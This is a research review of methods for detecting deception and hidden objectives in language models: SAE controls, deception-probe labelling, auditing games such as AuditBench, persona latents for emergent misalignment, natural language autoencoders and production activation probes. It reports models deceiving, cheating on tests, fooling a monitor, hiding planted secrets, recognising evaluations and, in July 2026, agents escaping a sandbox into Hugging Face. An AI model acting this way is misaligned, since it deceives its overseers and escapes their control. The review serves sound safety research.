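In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was solvable. TopK allows the same number of active latents for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit leaves less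 room for alternative solutions.

In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real activations. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used help explain the 71%. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE that learns only those already captures much of the variance. Each of these features occurs in roughly 3% of activations or more, while the concepts a safety team looks for are usually rarer. If real SAEs behave the same way, they are likely to miss those concepts, and missing them would barely lower the explained variance.

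Unlike real concepts, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. They doubt this advantage carries over to real models, because TopK SAEs with random parts also came close to fully trained ones on Gemma's activations.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

For their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three controls. Each control restricts training of either the encoder, which determines when latents are active, or the decoder, which holds their directions. In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder's directions are random and never change, so only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so only the decoder and the activation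 thresholds learn. In the soft-frozen-decoder control, the decoder's directions start random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They compared the controls with fully trained SAEs on four measures. One was explained variance, and another was an interpretability score, which measures how accurately GPT-4o mini could tell from a latent's description which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how accurately an SAE probe can distinguish two groups of texts using only the latent that best separates them. Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, if a researcher transfers some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

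The best control scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The figures were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. But no single control achieved all three. These are the averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
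|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Taking the best of three controls on each measure favours the controls, just as reporting the best of many SAE probes would favour SAEs.

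Korznikov and colleagues say that the controls "match" trained SAEs, but their own significance tests only partly support this. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the two were equal, because there were three runs of each kind. A fairer summary is that training usually helped, but by much less than one would expect if the scores measured what the SAE had learned. In one-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.50, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

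The causal-editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing could score up to 0.5. At one layer of Llama, the score barely distinguished a frozen decoder that explained none of the variance and probed at chance (0.485) from the fully trained SAE (0.527).

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that matches the trained SAE at editing, so how much it can learn matters. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 starting directions lies within the allowed distance of a given concept's direction. They conclude that the control must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through tiny adjustments.

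But a latent can be useful even if its direction only partly matches a concept. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to raise its similarity with a concept from 0 to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and calling it random is misleading.

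Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table combines those results with the frozen decoder that used the same kind of random starting directions. (The frozen decoder in the previous table did better on explained variance and probing because its random directions imitated the overall spread of real activations.)

| Minimum similarity to starting direction | Largest possible similarity to a perpendicular concept | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
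|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Most of the improvement in editing comes when the directions are first allowed to move a little. The editing result is therefore evidence that an SAE's directions need little movement to do well, but it is not evidence that random directions are enough. In probing, the completely frozen directions did slightly better than the ones that could move a little, so the finding that random directions probe nearly as well as learned ones does not depend on the soft-frozen control.

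Even the SAE with the frozen decoder has an encoder that trained on 500 million tokens and could learn when to activate each latent. All three controls also use activations from a fully trained Gemma, unlike the SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on random models. Gemma's activations contain information about sentiment, languages and professions, and among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with each of these. The controls therefore test what the SAE added to the activations, whereas Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the model having learned anything.

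Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a "critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the three controls and report the gap on each measure. This is a sensible minimum, though the frozen decoder and frozen encoder controls are more informative than the third.

### Other reasons to distrust the scores

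In 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found faults in these measures, without using random controls. It audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests and the source of several of the measures above. Two of the tests, which check whether deleting selected latents removes one concept and spares others, failed so badly that Chanin advises against using them. The rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and were worse at distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones, than the field had assumed.

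Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how explained variance can mislead. In many language models, a few entries of the activations are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly and ignores everything else explains 99%. When the error along the dominant direction is negligible,

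U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

where w is that direction's share of the variance, U_total is the share of all variance that the SAE fails to explain, and U_rest is the same share for everything outside the direction. For one Qwen model, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of latents by importance, meaning how much worse the model predicts text without the latent. Different training runs build the direction from different sets of latents, and those latents rank as the most important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed this. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where 87% of the top 50 recurred, so it probably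 does not explain the results of Korznikov and colleagues.

Reproducibility is a problem for ordinary latents too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, again including layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction and sparse probing results with 5 million tokens were already close to those with 500 million. Yet in one BatchTopK SAE, only 2% of the latents at 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token version, rising to 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same scores but mostly different latents. Unstable latents may still be meaningful, since earlier work cited in the paper found that they often cover the same small regions of activation space together, but a finding about a particular latent may not survive retraining.

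TopK, the exception in the artificial test, can lose rare latents when a text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, raising the number of latents that TopK keeps from 32 to 128 made the reconstruction more accurate but reduced this rate from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare latents. Common latents were much more stable. TopK keeps only the highest-scoring latents, and rare ones tend to be just above the cut-off, where a change of wording can push them out. A monitor built on a rare latent could therefore miss a deceptive statement because the model phrased it differently.

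### Random dictionaries and linear probes

Researchers judge a linear probe by its mistakes on new examples. But when an SAE reconstructs activations well and its latents have plausible descriptions, they have often inferred that the latents are the model's own concepts. The random controls undermine that inference, because an SAE can get most of the same score when the model has learned nothing or when the SAE's directions are random.

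The results with random SAEs also affect comparisons between SAE probes and linear probes. When an SAE probe does well on one latent, most of its accuracy may come from the activations and the labels used to choose that latent. Comparing it with a frozen decoder that has the same number of latents and is given the same labels would show how much the learned dictionary adds.

How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to conclude. A latent that responds to "trainers" detects that word even if the model is random. Someone who only wants to flag texts about a topic can test the latent on labelled texts without considering where the latent came from. Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion about Mythos when it treated active concealment features as a sign that the model was aware it was deceiving. That conclusion requires that the model has learned a concept of concealment and that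 the latent tracks it. Neither a good description of the latent nor a high average interpretability score can establish this.

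## 2025 and 2026: detecting deception and hidden objectives

In most of the earlier comparisons, researchers could check their labels. Anyone can see whether a sentence mentions a living room, and people can at least discuss whether a request is harmful. A commitment about misalignment would concern deception or a hidden objective, and labeling those means making a claim about what the model believes and wants. Wrong labels distort the scores of both the new detector and the baseline. Sometimes a developer doesn't know what to look for and so has no labels to train a probe on.

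### What counts as a deceptive example

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested their deception probes partly on an insider trading scenario. A language model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which shares an author, Bilal Chughtai, with the probe paper, questions whether such a lie is what a safety team wants to detect. It defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. But the prompt casts the model as Alpha, so the model may treat the lie as part of a story that its real user knows is fiction. A probe that flags the transcript may then have detected role-play rather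 than strategic deception.

They looked for signs of this in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent, and the President asks it whether some classified documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The researchers then asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who probably wrote the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers admit that such questions may themselves make a model suspicious.

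Deceptive behaviour can also be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than an attempt to change what someone believes, like a poker player's bluff. Smith and colleagues argue that the sleeper agents on which Anthropic's probes had scored above 99% may simply be responding to a trigger. They also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. To tell which, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether it behaves differently.

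Labels can also be wrong when a prompt changes what the model believes, because researchers often label a statement as a lie if the model says the opposite in another context. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it said that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. They think the prompt changed the model's belief, which would make the statement honest. But with the MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

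One way to avoid judging intent is to detect lies instead, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be false. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) took this approach, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. One of their early tests asked a biology question, told the model that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool the user would hardly have added the explanation. (Kretschmar and colleagues have since changed this test.)

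Labels can also come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But these labels make it harder to compare a probe with a black-box classifier prompted to read the transcript. A classifier that sees the reasoning can find the evidence for each label there, and a probe may succeed by responding to the same words. A probe would be most useful for detecting deception that the model does not write down, but such deception is labeled honest, so this kind of test cannot show which method detects it better.

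Smith and colleagues suggest that probes trained on simple cases may also work on strategic deception, but nobody can confirm this without trustworthy examples of such deception. A bad score would not show that the probes fail, because a perfect detector of strategic deception might ignore test examples that are only reflexes.

### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers can get more reliable labels by planting a secret in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an auditing game, asking four teams to find a model's hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, and some of the teams used SAEs. But four teams are too few to easily separate a tool's effect from its users' skill, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

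Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore used small language models as auditors. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

- Taboo gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Secret Side Constraint follows an extra instruction encoded in base64 without revealing what it says.
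- User Gender answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

The baseline auditor saw only a prompt and the model's answer. Other auditors also got information from the model's activations. One source was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into next-word predictions as if it came from the last layer. Another was an SAE, whose latents the researchers ranked by

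score(f) = (average activity of f in the prompt) × log(1 / d_f)

where d_f is how often latent f is active in general. This is the idea behind TF-IDF, applied to latents instead of words.

On ordinary prompts, both sources raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, the researchers extracted the same information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This information did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except on the base64 task, because the original model could already decode some base64. The improvement therefore came from what the models had learned about their secrets.

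The second set of prompts asked for the secret directly, and the models usually refused. On these prompts, Cywiński and colleagues also tried black-box methods. In prefilling, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the researcher has the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy may apply only to the assistant's role. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the base64 and gender tasks. The internal tools also beat the baseline on those tasks, but by less, and almost nothing worked on Taboo.

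This comparison does not show that activations contain less information than outputs. A model can refuse without using its secret, so its activations during a refusal may contain little information about the secret, whereas a prefilled answer makes the model use it. A closer comparison would apply the logit lens or the SAE while the model continues the prefilled text.

An earlier draft of the paper reported better results for the internal tools. The researchers had trained the Taboo and User Gender models only on examples related to their secrets, which biased the activations towards the secrets and made these tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. A planted secret can therefore be too easy to read from a model's activations, even when it is hard to get the model to say it.

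The study also did not test the very simple baseline of talking to the models for longer. Its auditors worked from a single answer, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets through longer conversation alone.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such conversations as their baseline in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. The weaker secrecy training showed the model good answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version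 also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the default set-up, it could write system prompts and chat with the audited model over several turns. Each of the other 12 set-ups added one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each model.

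| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| None | 35.5% | 0 |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% | −0.5 to −1.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 |
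| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper, agents never used the tool.

The five internal tools were an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They helped mainly with the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. The SAE and the logit lens helped little with any group. The black-box tools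 also helped little with the hardest group, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

SAEs did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. An auditing agent that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, which showed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the SAE may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

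Agents often missed a model's hidden behavior even when their tools found relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Honesty steering hurt the agents' results because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents pursued these false confessions. An accurate detector could fail this test because its user cannot interpret the output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve.

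The best black-box tools had an advantage because they could try more. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens excluded tool outputs, so the helper model's experiments did not count toward it. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracles read activations only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. *AuditBench* shows which complete tools worked best as built. Separating the value of reading activations from the value of trying better prompts would take another experiment, such as one where the helper model also writes the prompts for the SAE.

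A developer with a safety commitment would also need a false-positive rate. The benchmark does not measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 models have one and the agent may make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

Black-box methods are not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which people with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But that result suggests that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, which could make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

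### The misaligned persona latent

OpenAI also compared a model before and after training to find a latent whose discovery became a prominent argument for SAEs. Researchers had already found that a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, may start to recommend crimes or express malice in answer to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o by training the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

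They then looked for the cause of the misalignment with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much higher their average activity was in the misaligned models. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that made the original model most misaligned when amplified. The strongest was latent 10, which is active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Amplifying it made GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

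Wang and colleagues did not need labelled examples of a "toxic persona", but they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that provoked it and used a grader to label it. When they tried the first step without the test questions, comparing activity on the fine-tuning data instead, latent 10 was still among the top 100, and a person reading through those might have noticed it. They did not know how to do the second step, which tests what a latent causes, for a misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified.

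The change in latent 10 separated all the misaligned models in the main experiment from the aligned ones. This is not an independent test, because the researchers had used some of those models to help choose which latents to consider. However, they say that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant latents.

The early-warning results are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, though that model scored zero for misalignment.

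In both cases, the baseline was one black-box evaluation with 44 questions and a strict grader. Other black-box tests found that the cheating model was more likely than a comparable honest model to claim results from tools it did not have, to remove safety oversight and to invent facts about events after its training. A developer who ran those tests could have learned that something was wrong without using a latent. For the models with 5% bad data, the paper's main comparison does not show whether a broader set of questions would have given an equally early warning.

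Difference-in-means is another obvious baseline here, and the same grader could supply the labels for it. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work by Soligo and colleagues, who applied it to a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods. That matters for generating ideas quickly, but it doesn't show which direction detects misalignment better.

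Later work supports the basic finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models, and steering with single latents made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some latents that become less active during the harmful training can restore good behaviour. An alarm triggered only by rising activity would miss these latents.

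*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the persona as a small set of directions, extracted before any model has become misaligned. It requires a comparison with the same number of random directions. This control matters because changing enough directions of any kind might alter a model's behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) go further in doing without labels, because they describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn an activation h into a written description z. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ(z). Training reduces the average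 error

L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A description that yielded only the average activation would score 0, and a perfect description would score 1. Their finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text up to the chosen point. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which lowered the score only slightly. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input text, and further training did not reduce them. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

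Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained known information, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%, so the NLA had already reached most of its final performance after the initial training on summaries. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tests. They used the tests only to compare NLAs with one another, so the results don't show that an NLA is better than reading the text.

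They also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its visible text. As expected, the share of flagged transcripts rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

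The same check, run as a control on 50 coding sessions from real use inside Anthropic, flagged two. Both sessions were about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have picked up their subject rather than a belief about the situation. With 50 sessions, the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The check also flags a transcript if the grader flags any one of 50 descriptions, so small error rates add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged.

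Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name two alternatives that need less compute, a linear probe and a follow-up question asking the model whether the transcript came from a test, but they report no comparison with either. They worry that a follow-up question might cause the model to notice clues it had missed, or that a deceptive model would lie. Both are good reasons to want an internal method, but they support a linear probe equally well, and a probe would need far less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

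In a related experiment, the researchers trained NLAs to answer specific questions about activations and compared them with simpler models that had first learned to reproduce the text just before an activation. The simpler models were often about as good and took less compute to train, though some of them failed to answer the question in one of the tests.

### The auditing game again

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from the model in the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, was trained on invented research about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, while concealing this. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knowingly exploits these biases.

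Another Anthropic team had already replaced the human players with agents in 2025. Those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented research, but failed with one trained on text without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. They therefore trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text, and gave an agent different combinations of the SAE, the NLA, conversation and a search of the training data.

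| Access to training data | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable help |
| All stages of training | Raised the success rate | No reliable help |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented research | No benefit over search alone | No reliable help |

In the last case, the agents usually searched for something like "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. They did worse when they had all the data, because they searched the later stages first, expecting to find the cause there. Text search was the best baseline in this game, but only when the agent searched the right part of the data. An outside auditor would often have no training data to search, and in that setting the NLA did something the SAE could not.

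Some choices probably helped the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model biases. At a later layer, its output mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor who did not know the answer would not have known which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents, as it would in a real audit. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

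Black-box methods such as prefilling and user persona sampling are also meant to get a model to reveal what it has learned. Since they did best on *AuditBench*, an agent with these methods and a helper model would be a hard baseline for an NLA to beat on this task.

### A fair baseline without labels

When there are no labels, a researcher can compare two investigations instead of two classifiers. If the investigator already has a set of tools B, the value of adding a new tool T is

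V = P(success with B and T) − P(success with B)

This measures what a method adds to those already available, as Kantamneni and colleagues' "quiver of arrows" does. The result depends on what B contains. *AuditBench* added one tool at a time to ordinary chat, so it does not show whether activation oracles would help an agent that already had prefilling and a helper model. For a fair test of an internal tool, B would include the best black-box methods and a search of the training data if the developer has it. Both investigations should have the same total budget, including the computing that the tools use.

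The investigator should sometimes get a model without the planted fault, and should not know which kind it has. Otherwise a tool that produces alarming descriptions of every model could look useful. Cywiński and colleagues' control, which extracted the same information from the model before it had learned its secret, is a simple version of this test. A developer auditing a real model has no version that is certain to be free of faults, but could run the tool on an earlier checkpoint to see whether the findings are new to the current model.

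Planted faults are still a substitute for real ones, so it matters whether researchers can confirm a finding by other means. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Those examples were evidence of the fault whether or not the NLA's account of the model's thinking was right.

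Once a tool has suggested a specific fault, researchers can write examples of it, test the model on them and train a linear probe. If the tool is kept as a monitor, it should be tested against that probe. With deception, the labelling problem recurs, because the examples researchers write may be role-play or reflexes rather than deception.

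## 2025 and 2026: the detectors developers run and what their commitments require

By early 2026, AI developers were running activation probes, which research papers use as a baseline. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of new research on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run filters that begin with a probe. According to the roundup, probes now withstand jailbreaks well enough for production use and cost orders of magnitude less to run than language-model classifiers. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system that also begins with activation classifiers.

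Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these probes to catch misuse by people, such as a user trying to talk the model out of a refusal. OpenAI uses its probes to catch misbehaviour by the model, such as an agent entering a system it has no permission to use. Misuse is easier to detect because examples of it are easier to label than examples of deception.

### Why a probe costs so little

A separate monitor has to read the whole conversation again, whereas a probe reuses activations that the model already computes while writing its answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* therefore counts no extra compute for them. McKenzie and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries, so a linear probe on one layer needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A language model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so even a small monitor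 with 8 billion parameters would need about a million times as many.

The probe's output is

p = σ(f(A))

where A is a table with one row of activations per token, f turns the table into a single score, and σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. One of the main design choices is how f combines the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues believe they were the first to use two of their methods for probes. One is a softmax, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and the other is the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores over a short window and takes the highest average.

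Suppose a probe scores the six tokens of one conversation as 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 and those of another as 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0. Ranking by the highest single score would make the first conversation look more worrying, though it may contain just one alarming word. The highest average over three consecutive tokens is 2 for the first conversation and 3 for the second, so ranking by that average puts the second higher.

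This study compared probes, the new method, with language-model monitors as the baselines, so the baselines were the more expensive option. Which method is newer doesn't matter to a developer choosing a monitor.

### Filters for misuse

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Constitutional classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise exchanges that break a written set of rules. The researchers compared a linear probe with two classifiers that run as separate models, a small one built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an even smaller one. By default, the probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects.

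The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They then measured how often attacks succeeded, which is more informative for a developer than AUROC. The probe performed nearly as well as the separate classifiers, and the researchers concluded that linear probes could work as the first stage of a larger system.

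If all of those WildChat conversations were harmless, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong refusals in a million conversations. Each error would deny one user one answer, which a developer may well accept.

The researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels in their synthetic data with "soft" labels, which were the scores that a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 gave to each exchange. A soft label of 0.6 marks an exchange as borderline, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. Training on more than about a quarter of the exchanges did not improve the probe. The probe takes less compute to run than the classifier it imitates, but somebody first had to build that classifier, and the probe may have inherited its mistakes. To build a deception probe this way, a developer would first need a classifier that reliably recognises deception.

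Anthropic's two-stage system uses the probe's score to decide which exchanges go to the small classifier. If the classifier uses C units of compute per exchange and the probe sends it a fraction r of exchanges, the second stage uses rC units per exchange, averaged over all exchanges. Sending 5% of exchanges, for example, would save 95% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

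The probe also contributes to the final decision, which uses the average of the two detectors' logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −1 (27%), the average is 0.5 (62%). *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that combining the two kinds of detector improved robustness and reduced computation, so adding the probe helped even though the probe alone was slightly worse than the classifier.

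*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a Google team called Gemini Introspection with adding probes to the Gemini models that customers use. The researchers also used a "helpful-only" version of Gemini, which does not refuse harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had suggested this use of probes less than a year earlier.

### Monitoring for misbehaviour by the model

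OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes activation classifiers that run on every token the model generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

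OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, though this varied widely between workloads. A probe uses almost no compute, so the later stages presumably account for most of this.

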